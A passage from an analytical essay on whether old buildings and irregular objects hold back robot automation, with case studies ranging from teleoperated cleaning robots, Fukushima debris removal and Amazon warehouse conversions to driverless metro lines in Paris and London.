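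But the argument depends heavily on how common those objects are. If only one object in 200 is like this, they barely matter. The proportion must vary a lot by job, since a cleaner in an old house mostly touches ordinary things, while someone rewiring it works with old fittings all day.

The retry case also assumes that the first failure does no harm and that the second attempt is just as likely to work as the first. That is reasonable for a dropped towel but too optimistic for an antique lock, because a robot that misjudged the lock once will probably misjudge it again, and may have snapped the key on the first attempt.

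### Learning on site and from the web

One reply is that a robot can learn an odd object on site, from a few demonstrations or its own trial and error. Some evidence suggests that data from a company's own work helps. Weave's robots fold clothes at a laundromat in San Francisco. In *The Physical Intelligence Layer*, a collection of customers' accounts (Physical Intelligence, 2026), Weave reports that the robots had 42% fewer runs of missed grasps and needed 50% fewer interventions from remote staff per load of laundry when their model's general training included Weave's recordings.

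Teaching a robot on site makes sense when it will repeat the task many times, such as folding clothes in a laundromat. If an electrician has to show a robot how to replace a one-off fuse box, the job is already done by the end of the lesson. On-site teaching makes more sense for an antique that people use often. A lift with a folding gate may be the only one of its kind, but if a delivery robot takes it fifty times a day, an afternoon of teaching is worthwhile. So rarity is much more of an obstacle to repairing and replacing old things than to using them.

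Robots can learn by trial and error when a few mistakes would do little harm. A robot can pull a sticking drawer in different ways until one works, but people are unlikely to let it experiment on a gas valve, where a mistake could cause a leak.

Another reply is that robots could use general knowledge from the web. The π0.5 experiments gave this some support, since web images and text seem to have helped that model recognise unfamiliar objects. Hobbyists have put manuals and repair videos for many old machines online, so a model might recognise a 1950s sewing machine and identify which screw to undo first. But it could not learn from those sources how tight the screw is on a particular machine. And a machine that a factory's own fitters built in 1962 probably has no manual.

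### What remote assistance costs

Remote assistance is probably the best reply, because the person helping needs no robot training data for the object and can reason about it. Its cost depends mainly on how often robots ask for help and how long each call lasts. If an operator costs *w* per hour, each robot needs help for a share *h* of its working time, and operators spend a share *u* of their paid time helping, then

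cost per robot-hour = *w* × *h* / *u*

Home robots have mostly been expensive. Fortune (2025) reported that 1X's Neo robot did none of its tasks autonomously in a Wall Street Journal reporter's test, and that an employee in a virtual-reality headset would take over for complicated chores. In July 2026 the start-up Tau Robotics began offering cleaning by humanoid robots in San Francisco for $30 an hour. Its chief executive, Alex Koch, says in ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) that a person operates the robot from a central location with help from AI.

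By November, Tau was charging $60 for a weekly visit by two robots or $100 for a single visit, and had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings. Its co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl said the robot could vacuum and mop without human help, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026).

Warehouse robots need much less help. Ultra, another of Physical Intelligence's customers, says one of its robots packed online orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of time, as Weave's autonomy figure is, a person helped for about two minutes an hour.

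Suppose an operator costs $25 an hour, an invented figure. If the operator drives one robot all the time, help costs $25 per robot-hour. At Ultra's level, with operators helping for half of their paid time, it costs $1.80. Operators need some idle time because calls overlap. If one person looks after 20 robots that each need help 3.6% of the time, at random moments, two or more will need it at once about 16% of the time.

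For Tau, this difference could decide whether the business is viable. Each robot costs $50,000 to make, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026). If a robot worked for 6,000 hours, that would be about $8 an hour. With a full-time operator, it would cost about $33 an hour before repairs and transport, more than the original price of a cleaning. If the robot needed help a quarter of the time and operators were busy 80% of their time, the total would fall to about $16 an hour.

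Rare objects alone would not make remote assistance this expensive. In the 20-step example, a robot that handed every unfamiliar object to a person would call for help once per job on average. If the person succeeded 99% of the time, the job's success rate would return to 82%. A five-minute call would cost about $2, or $4 if operators spent half their time waiting. Few customers would reject a robot plumber over an extra $4 per job. Tau and Neo need much more help because their robots also struggle with ordinary chores, which is a problem of task difficulty.

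Help from a remote operator has two limits. The robot has to recognise that it needs help before it does any damage, and a seized valve may give no warning. The robot's hands and sensors also limit what the operator can do, as Ai and colleagues' shirt-folding test suggested. On Tau's first visit to the MIT Technology Review reporter's flat, the robot struggled on the front stairs and stalled repeatedly. The stairs may not have caused all of this, since Weinzierl said that heat had shut down the remote operator's equipment. The second visit went better, but the robot still knocked things over and left taps dripping, Newsroom America reports.

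Ultra also uses interventions from calls for help as training data to improve the next version of its model. An object that is rare in any one building could therefore become familiar once operators have dealt with it in a hundred buildings, but this doesn't help with one-of-a-kind objects.

### Melted fuel at Fukushima

Nuclear clean-up is a harder test of these replies, because every damaged reactor is different, nobody knows exactly what is inside, and the budgets are large. People also steer most of the robots, so remote assistance is available from the start.

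Fuel melted in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan after the tsunami of March 2011. *AI robots and drones to assist in Fukushima nuclear plant cleanup* (Ida, 2026) reports that the reactors contain 880 tons of debris. The debris is a mixture of fuel and melted structural parts, and its condition was one of the unknowns. In 2019 a probe reached deposits near the bottom of Unit 2. It could grip and move some of them, but others looked much harder to deal with (Marcus, 2026, *A telescoping robot retrieves fuel debris*).

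The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had planned to remove the first sample in 2021, but a telescoping device didn't retrieve it until thirteen years after the accident. The piece was barely larger than a grain of rice. By October 2026, two rounds of retrieval had produced about 0.9 grams (Jiji Press, *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor*, 2026), or about a billionth of the total.

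On 2 October TEPCO began inserting a robot arm into Unit 2. *На аварийной «Фукусиме-1» в реактор запустили 22-метровую роботизированную «руку»* (Jin, 2026) gives the arm's length as 22 metres. The work should take about half a year. It includes cutting away rails and cables with high-pressure water jets and collecting images and 3D data, which engineers will use to design new equipment. TEPCO expects to resume removing debris in 2027, but probably only several grams. It plans bulk removal at Unit 3 for fiscal 2037, according to 김 (2026) in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입*.

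Radiation and access account for much of this slowness. Without radiation, workers could walk in, look at the debris, cut the rails away and free a stuck robot. Instead, the arm has to enter through an opening in the containment vessel once used to remove control-rod equipment, and another remote tool has to clear anything that blocks its path. Radiation also strengthens the mechanisms in the rare-object argument, because facts that a person could check in a minute stay unknown for years.

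The used-fuel pool in the same building helps separate the effect of radiation from that of irregularity, because its 615 fuel assemblies are factory-made bundles of rods in known places. Radiation on that floor reaches 3 to 5 millisieverts per hour, according to Jiji Press' *N-Fuel Removal from Fukushima No. 2 Reactor Pool Begins* (2026). At that rate, a worker would receive 20 millisieverts, roughly the average yearly limit in Japan, in four to seven hours, so TEPCO uses a remote-controlled crane. The crane started in June 2026 and by mid-August had removed all 28 unused assemblies and seven of the 587 spent ones, according to Japan Times' *Tepco begins removal of radioactive spent fuel from Fukushima No. 2 reactor* (2026). An assembly weighs roughly a quarter of a tonne, so the crane lifted about nine tonnes in eleven weeks, while two rounds of debris retrieval had yielded less than a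 gram.

Remote machines can work at a good pace in a radioactive building when the objects are regular and a crane can reach them. But comparing this with TEPCO's work on the melted fuel exaggerates the effect of irregularity, because the radiation there is far stronger, the way in is much narrower, and TEPCO was only trying to collect samples.

Unit 1 is a closer comparison. It has a similar pool with 392 spent assemblies, but a hydrogen explosion in 2011 left its upper floors full of wreckage. Suzuki (2026), in *Fukushima nuke plant struggles to clear radioactive waste debris*, reports that TEPCO has to clear this wreckage before it can remove the fuel, and that it was still there fifteen years after the accident. The wreckage doesn't explain the whole delay, because Unit 2 had no such wreckage over its pool and did not start fuel removal until 2026 either. Most of the fifteen years must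 have other causes, such as radiation, the construction of remote equipment and TEPCO's order of work.

Some of the remaining delay comes from limited storage space rather than robots. TEPCO needs new storage buildings for the wreckage from Unit 1. It also scheduled a pause in fuel removal at Unit 2 from October 2026, partly to make room in the plant's shared pool. It still aims to empty the Unit 2 pool by the end of fiscal 2028.

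Sellafield, a nuclear site in north-west England, is a better example of an old place because its problems come mostly from early design and record-keeping. One of its silos began taking radioactive metal waste in the early 1950s, and the designers didn't plan for emptying it. Records of its contents are incomplete. Engineers had to cut openings in the concrete wall and install shielded doors before a remotely operated grab could lift out the first waste in 2023. The grab picks up whatever is there and drops it into steel boxes, so nobody has to program it for each object. This avoids much of the irregularity inside the silo, but the openings and doors had to suit that building.

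The Japanese government and TEPCO now want AI-controlled robots. They plan to set up a consortium with start-ups, manufacturers and universities by the end of 2026, and 김 reports that the economy ministry intends to budget about 400 billion yen for related work. Candidates include survey drones and arms that cut and remove pipes. AI could make such machines faster and let one person supervise several of them. But skilled people already steer the current machines, and they still have to work through narrow openings without knowing what lies under the debris. Remote operation should have gone much faster if better judgement were all that was missing.

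### A robot for old floors

Most old buildings are far easier for a robot than a melted reactor, and the British company Q-Bot has built one for them. It insulates suspended timber floors, which sit above an empty space. Up to 10 million British homes have such floors, and an estimated 95% of the floors are uninsulated, according to CORDIS's *Fast and economic insulation of buildings using robotic systems*, a report on an EU-funded project. Installers usually take up the carpets and floorboards to fit insulation between the joists.

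Q-Bot's robots work under the floor instead. Ingenia's *Heating homes with robots* describes how a survey robot first enters the space and makes a 3D map with visual and thermal information, which people use to decide whether to go ahead. The energy company E.ON, which has worked with Q-Bot, says the survey also covers moisture, ventilation and the health of the floor, so people learn some of the hidden facts before the spraying starts. A second robot, which folds to fit through an air vent or a small hatch, then climbs over the rubble and sprays foam onto the underside of the floor. The job takes one or two days.

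Q-Bot tried different levels of autonomy and settled on a mixture. A person steers by camera and inspects the work, while the robot handles some of the sensing, movement and spraying. The robot's main advantage is therefore that it fits into spaces too small for a person, and it can do without much of the judgement a fully autonomous robot would need. The houses also differ less than they seem to. Housing Technology reports that one housing association picked 50 homes for Q-Bot, mostly built before the 1930s, because they had the right kind of floor. The rooms above may vary widely, but the robot mostly meets joists, low walls and rubble. When some spaces proved too tight, Q-Bot made a narrower robot.

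Uptake has been small. Q-Bot treated more than 120 homes in Britain and France during the two-year project that ended in October 2017, and it then saw an opportunity to insulate hundreds of thousands of homes within five years. A later, undated article in Renewable Energy Installer reports more than 2,000 installations in Britain since 2012, or about one for every 5,000 of the uninsulated floors. Endole's *Q-Bot* listed the company as active, with 47 employees and £174,000 in the bank.

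None of these sources cites irregular houses as a reason for Q-Bot's slow growth. Each crew needs expensive equipment, and an installation partner in northern England told Inside Housing that it had spent £200,000 on equipment and created three jobs. The insulation also saves little, typically about £110 a year for a home with gas heating. Hardly anyone was insulating these floors by hand either, so weak demand probably explains more of the slow growth than conditions under the floorboards do.

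## Are new sites, built without old constraints, fully automated?

In a new factory or warehouse, worn parts and missing drawings can't explain why people still do a job by hand. The job may be too hard for robots, or the owner may have found that people do it more cheaply.

Even the newest car plants and warehouses employ hundreds or thousands of people. Their jobs, and whether robots already do those jobs elsewhere, give some idea of why people are still there.

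### Car plants and Tesla's retreat

Robots do most of the early work in car production, but people do most of the final assembly. In the body shop, clamps hold identical steel panels in place while robots make nearly all the welds. In final assembly, workers add the dashboard, seats, hoses, trim and wire harness to the painted body. Many of these parts bend, come in dozens of variants or have to go in through a door opening. The harness is the extreme case, and Kienle and colleagues noted that workers still fit most harnesses by hand.

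Tesla tried to automate much more of final assembly for the Model 3, which it began building in Fremont, California, in 2017. In its first-quarter shareholder letter, Tesla (2018) admitted to "adding too much automation too quickly". The company went back to manual or semi-automatic work in parts of the battery-module line and the system that moves materials, and in two steps of final assembly. It called this change temporary. Machines continued to fit seats, wheels and instrument panels.

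Some of the trouble came from carrying parts, which needs little dexterity. Tesla had designed the main assembly line to work with hundreds of robotic lifters that brought components to it. In its second-quarter letter, Tesla (2018) blamed the density of the line and the lifters' downtime. Even rare faults can cause frequent stoppages when any one machine can stop the whole line. If a hypothetical line had 300 such lifters, and each worked 99.9% of the time, the line would run only 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰).

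Tesla then built a second, simpler line in a large tent outside the factory, laid out like the line for its older models. Cars from the simpler line cost about as much to assemble as those from the first line and were about as good. Final assembly, excluding components, made up only about 3% of the cost of a Model 3, so even a flawless robot line could not have saved much.

The Fremont factory dates from the 1960s, and the old building may have forced Tesla to pack the first line tightly. But the lifters and conveyors were new, and Tesla had planned the line around them. Business Standard quotes Max Warburton, an analyst at Sanford C. Bernstein, who wrote that "automation in final assembly doesn't work" and that Volkswagen and General Motors had tried it and failed. Warburton overstated the problem, since Tesla's machines were fitting wheels at the time, but the Fremont building doesn't easily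 explain similar trouble at two other companies.

Since then, robots have taken over at least one cable job in battery production. In December 2025 the battery maker CATL announced that humanoid robots called Xiaomo were working on a battery-pack line in Luoyang, China. According to Yicai Global's *China's CATL Deploys Embodied Intelligent Robots at Luoyang Battery Plant*, they connect high-voltage test plugs to finished packs for the final check before the packs leave the line. Workers used to connect the plugs by hand.

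A vision-language-action model controls the robots. Pandaily's *Embodied AI Humanoid Robots Deployed at CATL Battery Production Line at Scale* reports that they produce three times as much per day as people did. Since they work at about human speed, the extra output presumably comes from longer hours, such as three shifts instead of one.

This job is much narrower than fitting a harness. Each test plug goes to a designated place on the pack, and a missed connection should be easy to notice because the test won't run. Someone fitting a harness has to thread it through the car body, clip it down and plug in dozens of connectors. If one isn't pushed in fully, it may not fail until the car is on the road. CATL has also begun using a heavier robot from the Chinese company Galbot that can lift 50 kilograms with its two arms, according to AutoTechInsight's *CATL partners Galbot to deploy humanoid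 robots on battery production line*. Lifting and plugging in are both progress, but they don't cover most of the work of fitting a harness.

People had been inserting test plugs in modern battery plants, so old buildings can't explain why the job stayed manual. It seems to have been automated because robots got better at it.

### Sewing clothes and assembling phones

A sewing machine automates the stitching, but a person usually lines up the edges of the cloth and guides them around curves. Cloth has no rigid part for a robot to hold. When a gripper lifts a sleeve, the sleeve changes shape, and a second layer of cloth may slide or stick to the first.

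In 2016 the inventor Jonathan Zornow got around this by stiffening the cloth with a plastic that dissolves in water, so that an ordinary industrial arm could move the pieces through a sewing machine. The stiffener washed out afterwards. This applies what Autor called environmental control to the material instead of the building. The method requires soaking and drying every piece before sewing, and clothing makers haven't adopted it widely.

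Where wages are low, new factories have little reason to automate fully. In late 2023 Bangladesh set its minimum wage for garment workers at 12,500 taka a month, then about $113. Amazon puts the average value of pay and benefits in its American warehouses at $29 an hour, according to WHYY's *Why Amazon is doubling down on robots*. Four hours of work there cost about as much as a month at the Bangladeshi minimum. A new clothes factory in Dhaka will therefore have rows of people at sewing machines, and probably still would if a sewing robot were available for $50,000.

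High wages don't ensure that new sites are fully automated either. Adidas opened two new, highly automated shoe factories in Germany and the United States but closed both by 2020. It planned to use some of their methods at its suppliers in Asia.

Electronics plants have much the same divide as car plants. Placement machines put tens of thousands of components an hour onto circuit boards, which lie flat while the components arrive on reels in a fixed order. People then fit the boards, batteries, cameras and flexible cables into the case. This work is hard for robots, as are the computer cables in Epoch AI's survey. Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles most iPhones, has automated much more slowly than it planned. Its founder, Terry Gou, said in 2011 that it would have a million robots within three years. By 2016 it had installed about 40,000 in China.

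Phones also change quickly. A car model typically stays in production for six or seven years and a phone for one or two, so a machine that fits only one phone has far less time to pay for itself. A new building can't remove this kind of irregularity, because it comes from changes in the work done inside.

### A shaver factory said to run without workers

The Philips shaver factory in Drachten, the Netherlands, often appears on lists of "lights-out" factories, which supposedly run with nobody inside. According to one widely repeated account, it has 128 robots and nine people, who check the finished shavers.

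A New York Times reporter who visited in 2012 also found 128 robot arms, but several dozen workers on each shift. One arm put three bends in a pair of connector wires and slipped them into holes almost too small to see. It could do this because every wire was the same and arrived in the same position. The workers inspected shavers and kept the machines running. Counting only the inspectors would understate the workforce, and neither number includes the engineers who design a new line when the shaver changes.

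Philips had another shaver plant in Zhuhai, in southern China, where people did the assembly by hand. Drachten needed about a tenth as many workers. Robots could assemble shavers, so the difficulty of the task can't be the main reason people did it in Zhuhai. Lower Chinese wages are a much likelier reason. The automated plant was also at the older site. Philips has made shavers in Drachten since the 1950s and had installed new production lines there.

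### Amazon's new warehouse and its conversions

Amazon offers a better comparison, because one company is putting similar robots into new and existing warehouses in the same country. Its template is a warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, that opened in 2024. *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots* (New York Times, October 2025), which describes internal Amazon documents, reports that Shreveport used about a thousand robots and employed a quarter fewer people in its first year than it would have without automation. Amazon expected the reduction to reach about half in 2026.

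Shreveport still had about 2,000 employees. Just over 160, or 8%, were robot technicians, and most of the others were ordinary hourly workers. People barely touch an item once it is packaged, so most of the remaining handling comes earlier, with individual items such as a toothbrush or a frying pan. Amazon has said the site will employ 2,500 people when it is running fully. If the estimate of one half is right, the same work would otherwise take 5,000 people.

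Amazon planned about 40 copies of the Shreveport design by the end of 2027 and had begun converting older sites. Earlier generations of its robots needed new buildings, but The Robot Report writes that the company built this generation to fit existing facilities as well.

The main conversion in the documents is at Stone Mountain, near Atlanta. It had about 4,000 workers, and the plan was for it to handle 10% more items with as many as 1,200 fewer. That would cut the labour per item by up to 36%, since 2,800 people would do the work of 4,400. The cut is smaller than Shreveport's 50%, but The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that Stone Mountain has used robots since it opened in 2020. If those first robots had already saved 21% of the labour, the total saving would match Shreveport's. Amazon cautioned that the headcount could change, that the documents were incomplete, and that some converted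 sites would employ more people than before.

None of the conversions with a known opening date involves an old building. The warehouse in Homestead, Florida, was less than two years old when Amazon announced plans to close it for conversion, according to WLRN's *Hundreds of South Florida Amazon workers will be laid off* (2026). The Times called Stone Mountain outdated after five years. Warehouse equipment becomes outdated much faster than the building does, so even a new site can need conversion within a few years of opening.

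*Amazon seeks $16M tax break to turn Atlanta warehouse into package center* (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) describes a $500 million plan to buy an inactive warehouse, completed in 2020, on Campbellton Road and fill it with robots. *Inside Amazon's $536M Robotic Warehouse Where Humans Still Run the Show* (Ofonagoro, Abdullahi and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned robotic warehouse in Australia. Two conversions in Florida cost less. Supply Chain Dive covers the one in Homestead, and *Amazon to Cut 494 Jobs at Port St. Lucie Site in September* (WQCS, 2026) covers the one in Port St. Lucie. Sebastian Daily (2026) expects the Port St. Lucie site to reopen with more staff than it had before.

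| Site | Starting point | Staff before | Staff planned | Announced spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shreveport, Louisiana | New in 2024 | | 2,500 | |
| Australia | New, planned | | More than 1,000 | $536 million |
| Stone Mountain, Georgia | Robotic warehouse from 2020 | About 4,000 | As few as 2,800 | |
| Campbellton Road, Georgia | Inactive warehouse from 2020 | None | 750 | $500 million |
| Port St. Lucie, Florida | Working warehouse | About 850 | About 1,000 | $200 million |
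| Homestead, Florida | Shipping centre under two years old | At least 616 | About 1,000 | $200 million |

The staff numbers don't measure automation well, because the sites handle different volumes and some change function. Homestead used to be a shipping centre and will become a full warehouse that also stores goods, so a thousand people there may do far more work than before. Supply Chain Dive's report on Homestead doesn't mention robots, but Amazon has said that Port St. Lucie will get advanced robotics and automated conveyors.

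The building appears to be a small part of the project's cost. The county assessed the Campbellton Road warehouse and its 153 acres at $55.6 million, about a ninth of the project's budget. When most of the money goes to equipment, using an existing building saves little compared with constructing a new one.

Time is a bigger difference. Homestead closed in July 2026 and should reopen in the second half of 2028, and Port St. Lucie should also be shut until 2028. A new warehouse takes time to build too, but building it doesn't stop an existing site from shipping for two years. Amazon doesn't always have to close a site to add robots. At its large warehouse in Delaware, WHYY reports, about two dozen robotic arms already sort packages, and the company is adding new arms on another floor.

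By October 2026, Amazon had doubled its fleet of robotic arms within the year, according to a Chinese account of its results call (鲍, 2026). Its cost of fulfilling each item had also fallen for the fourth year in a row, although robots are only one possible reason. A Wall Street Journal analysis cited by Fortune (2025) found that Amazon had fewer employees per facility than at any time in 16 years, partly because it had opened many small delivery sites.

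*Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon planned to hire 300,000 seasonal workers in the United States for the 2026 holidays, up from 250,000 a year earlier. This is consistent with the plan to need fewer people per item, since Amazon may be selling more or relying more on temporary staff. The documents predicted more temporary staff at Stone Mountain.

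New robots don't always last, even with Amazon's budget. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), published on Amazon's website in October 2025, announced Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated robotic arms. Four months later, Amazon added a note that it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations, though it was keeping the underlying technology. Fortune's (2024) tour of a highly automated Amazon warehouse in Tennessee started late because staff were fixing a robotic system that had stopped.

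For warehouses, the evidence fits the weak claim better than the strong one. Amazon expects even a new building designed around robots to need half the usual labour, and a converted site may get close to that. Existing sites mainly add delay. Each has to wait its turn for conversion, and the work adds about two years if Amazon has to close the site. But these are large, recent buildings with flat floors and a single owner, so the comparison could look very different for hospitals from 1913.

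### New buildings are irregular while people are building them

Construction sites for new buildings have no legacy objects, but their layouts keep changing, and they still have few robots. These robots mostly do single steps such as demolition, bricklaying and surveying, according to Epoch AI.

Engineers have been developing construction robots since the 1960s and 1970s, about as long as robots for car plants. Adoption was still very low when Davila Delgado, Oyedele and colleagues looked for the reasons in *Robotics and automated systems in construction* (2019). They held three discussion groups with 28 experts, listed 11 obstacles based on the discussions and earlier research, and asked construction specialists in Europe to rate each one from 1 to 5.

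Economic obstacles facing contractors ranked as most important, followed by those facing clients, then technical problems and working culture as a combined group. These categories overlap, so the ranking may understate task difficulty. A bricklaying robot that a crew has to move, set up and fence off at every site is expensive because the robot can't handle irregular sites alone. A contractor filling in the questionnaire would probably tick "high cost", which would leave the technical cause out of the ranking.

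Davila Delgado and colleagues also say that a robot that does only one step brings extra safety requirements, is hard to combine with people working nearby, and doesn't connect with the steps before and after it. One response has been to build a temporary factory around the site, so that several robots can work under controlled conditions. Mining companies have found it easier to use driverless lorries and automatic drills, which the researchers attribute to mining's simpler tasks.

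### Houses made in factories

Builders can avoid much of the irregularity by making wall panels or whole bathrooms in a factory. The first construction robots made parts for modular homes in Japan, after robots had succeeded in the country's car industry. In Sweden, most new detached houses come at least partly from factories.

Katerra, a Californian start-up founded in 2015, tried to do it on a much larger scale. It raised about $2 billion, much of it from the Japanese investor SoftBank, and went bankrupt in June 2021. Katerra designed buildings, made components and acted as the main contractor while buying conventional construction firms. Projects ran late and over budget. The pandemic then disrupted its building work, and one of its main lenders collapsed.

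Robots may still be able to make the walls, but a factory has to pay for its machines whether or not orders arrive, and housing orders rise and fall with interest rates and planning decisions. In an invented example, a factory that costs $30 million a year to keep open spends $30,000 per home if it makes 1,000 homes a year and $75,000 if it makes 400. The higher figure could easily wipe out the factory's savings. A conventional builder in the same slump hires fewer subcontractors. The British insurer Legal & General stopped production at its modular-housing factory in Yorkshire in 2023, and blamed planning delays and a shortage of orders.

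Factory production also leaves some irregular work on site. Workers still have to dig foundations in whatever ground is there, connect the house to the sewer and align the modules at the joints. Much of the work inside these factories, such as wiring and plumbing, also remains manual, though a factory that can't count on orders for next year has little reason to pay for automating it. Failed ventures like Katerra are therefore poor evidence about how hard the tasks are to automate.

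### Low wages, short-lived products and old suppliers

Work in a new building can remain manual for reasons other than task difficulty, as the shaver workers in Zhuhai and the short life of a phone model suggest. A study that treated every remaining manual job at new sites as too hard for robots would overstate task difficulty, most of all in the countries with the lowest wages.

A new site can also depend on older factories and designs. A new warehouse receives goods from thousands of older factories, in packaging designed for shop shelves and human hands. A new car plant may have to build a car designed for assembly by somebody who can reach behind the dashboard. Tesla tried hard to avoid this with the Model 3. The car had one standard body frame, compared with more than 80 for the Model S. Its harness weighed half as much as the average, and its assembly line had fewer than 50 steps, about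 70% fewer than usual. Tesla still had to bring people back, so an old-fashioned design can't have been the whole problem.

Comparisons with new sites can also err in the other direction. Companies tend to build robot-friendly sites for work that robots already do fairly well, so these sites look more automated than new sites for a random selection of jobs would. Some jobs, such as rewiring old houses, have no new-site version, so a comparison of warehouses and car plants leaves out the jobs for which a building's age probably matters most.

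Amazon's planned delivery stations may soon provide another test. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon eyes ‘fully automated’ delivery stations*, reports on an internal plan, Project Tetromino, for stations where machines would arrange packages in the right order for loading into vans. The plan could use storage trays from the start-up Boxbot. If the stations open and still need many people, neither old buildings nor low wages will convincingly explain why.

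Until then, a rough way to sort the manual jobs at new sites is to check whether robots do them anywhere, at any price. Robots assemble shavers and plug in test connectors, so where people still do these jobs, the reason is probably cost or that the robots are recent. Threading a complete harness through a car body seems hard to automate, since car makers pay high wages, build the same model for years and still use people. Warehouse picking is in between, because Amazon's arms handle some products and people handle the rest. The number of people will depend on how quickly the arms improve and how many Amazon buys.

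## Where machines could already do the task, did old infrastructure still cause delay?

Driverless metro trains have carried passengers since 1981, and driverless vehicles have moved containers around a Rotterdam terminal since 1993. Since the technology exists, the remaining reasons people still drive trains and port vehicles elsewhere are the site, the money, and the unions, regulators and politicians involved. Driverless taxis came much later, but they run on existing streets without modification, so they give an idea of how fast machines spread when a site needs no retrofit.

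### Most metro lines still have drivers, including new ones

At the end of 2023, 14% of the world's metro lines were driverless, accounting for 11% of total line length, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), a survey by the International Association of Public Transport (UITP). A line counts as driverless here if its trains can run with no staff on board, known as grade 4 automation. At grade 3, trains carry an attendant but no driver. At grade 2, the train moves itself between stations, while a driver in the cab closes the doors and takes over if something goes wrong.

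In *What is GoA?*, the transport blogger CLondoner92 (2026) lists the Victoria, Central, Northern and Jubilee lines among the London Underground lines at grade of automation 2. The Victoria line has run at this grade since it opened in 1968. Converting these lines to driverless operation mainly requires replacing what the driver does at platforms and in emergencies.

Few existing metro lines become driverless. In its *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* (2020), UITP expected conversions to provide less than 7% of the growth in driverless lines by 2028. That is under 200 km, or about 1.4% of the length that had drivers in 2018. UITP blamed the complexity of converting a line while passengers are using it, but added that replacing the signalling on a working line is hard even if the drivers stay.

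New metro lines are driverless more often than old ones, but less often than one might expect. Between the end of 2013 and the end of 2023, the world's metros grew by about 9,500 km and the driverless part by about 1,600 km. So about 83% of the new length opened with drivers, more than 30 years after the first driverless line. In the last three of those years, the driverless share of the growth rose to nearly a third.

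These figures suggest that new track was roughly ten times as likely as existing track to be driverless, which is good evidence that existing sites matter. But planners also chose drivers for most new lines, where there were no old tunnels to work around. Some of the new track extended older lines and had to suit the trains already running there. The rest must have had drivers for other reasons, such as cost.

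### What a conversion has to change

A driver on a grade 2 train is there largely to notice problems, such as a coat caught in a door, a person on the track or smoke. A driverless line needs equipment that detects these problems or a layout that prevents them.

The usual solution at platforms is a wall of glass doors that opens only when a train is stopped behind it. In 2018, 77% of stations on driverless lines had such doors, and the alternative was sensors that detect anything on the track. The doors work only if every train stops in exactly the right place and has its own doors in the same positions. Old platforms may also need strengthening to carry the doors' weight.

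Driverless trains need control equipment, and the line usually needs new signalling. On most driverless lines, each train reports its position by radio, and a computer sends back how far the train can safely go. Staff in a control centre watch the whole line and talk to passengers.

Evacuation is harder to solve with equipment. If a train breaks down in a tunnel and nobody on board can lead the passengers out, they need a safe path, so builders of new metro tunnels include a walkway beside the track. London's deep tunnels are too narrow for one. Bull writes in *The Political Myth of the Driverless Tube Train* that widening the Central line's tunnels would cost billions of pounds, including the disruption to the city.

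### Paris converted two old lines

Paris opened Metro Line 1 in 1900 and automated it in 2012. It then automated Line 4, which is also more than a century old. According to Railway Gazette, the operator RATP and the regional transport authority decided in 2013 to automate Line 4. The line is 14 km long and carries 700,000 passengers a day.

Work on line 4 began in 2016. RATP's *La ligne 4 automatisée entre dans une nouvelle ère !* (2024) describes how crews raised and strengthened the platforms while trains kept running, then installed more than five kilometres of platform doors at 29 stations. In June 2022 RATP began testing automatic trains in off-peak hours, with a supervisor on board but no passengers. Four driverless trains started carrying passengers that September, and others replaced the rest of the fleet over the next 15 months. The last trains with drivers left the line in December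 2023, ten years after the decision to automate it.

The regional authority paid the full cost of the conversion, about €480 million. RATP avoided major service interruptions, which is probably one reason the work took so long.

Paris wanted better service and reliability, and automation could save more than wages. According to Railway News' *Paris Metro Line 4*, the shortest gap between trains on Line 4 fell from 105 to 85 seconds. That allows about 42 trains an hour instead of 34. But Railway News credits the shorter gap to the new signalling, which RATP could have installed while keeping its drivers.

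RATP plans to convert Line 13 next, and the regional authority has also chosen Lines 7 and 8. Madrid is converting its Line 6, one of the cases in UITP's *Complex Metro Projects* (2026). Old tunnels therefore don't rule out driverless trains. But in 2021 Bull could point to only a handful of conversions, in Nuremberg, Paris and Singapore, though more than 100 metro systems dated from before 2000.

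### London decided against it

In July 2020 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, called for driverless trains as a condition of funding for Transport for London (TfL). TfL assessed the idea in an internal business case dated August 2020, which was leaked to a drivers' union that October. Converting the whole Underground would have cost over £7 billion, according to Transport Network's *Driverless London Underground offers 'poor value for money'*. Extra revenue and lower running costs would have recovered only about a fifth of that, leaving a net cost of £5.6 billion.

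*Driverless Trains on London Underground* (Hawkins, 2020) summarises TfL's reasons. Line 1 in Paris has shallow tunnels with two tracks side by side, short distances between stations and mostly straight platforms. London's deep lines have a separate narrow tunnel for each track, no walkways, and some long distances between stations. Their platforms vary in height and curvature, and some have large gaps beside the train. TfL concluded that it would probably still need an attendant on each train, whose wages would cancel most of the savings on drivers. *Driverless Tube trains ‘would cost £7bn and still require onboard operator’* (Batchelor, 2020) reported that maintaining the extra safety systems would reduce the savings further.

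Irregularity within a single line adds to the cost. Turnham Green station has straight platforms that would suit platform doors, but Bull points out that they have to take both District and Piccadilly trains, whose doors are in different places. Platform doors that fit one train would block the other. At Bank the platforms curve, so the ends or the middle of each straight carriage swing out over the platform edge as it moves. Engineers can solve most of these problems one at a time, but a train that can run without staff at 40 stations still needs someone on board if the other ten require it.

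Later estimates are much higher. In a forum post, *The cost of driverless tube trains*, CyclingSid (2025) repeats figures that the mayor gave in December 2024 for three lines.

| Line | Approximate length | Cost | Cost per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Line 4 | 14 km | €480 million (spent) | €34 million |
| Piccadilly | 71 km | £4.9 billion, plus trains already on order | £69 million |
| Central | 74 km | £10 billion | £135 million |
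| Bakerloo | 23 km | £4.4 billion | £190 million |

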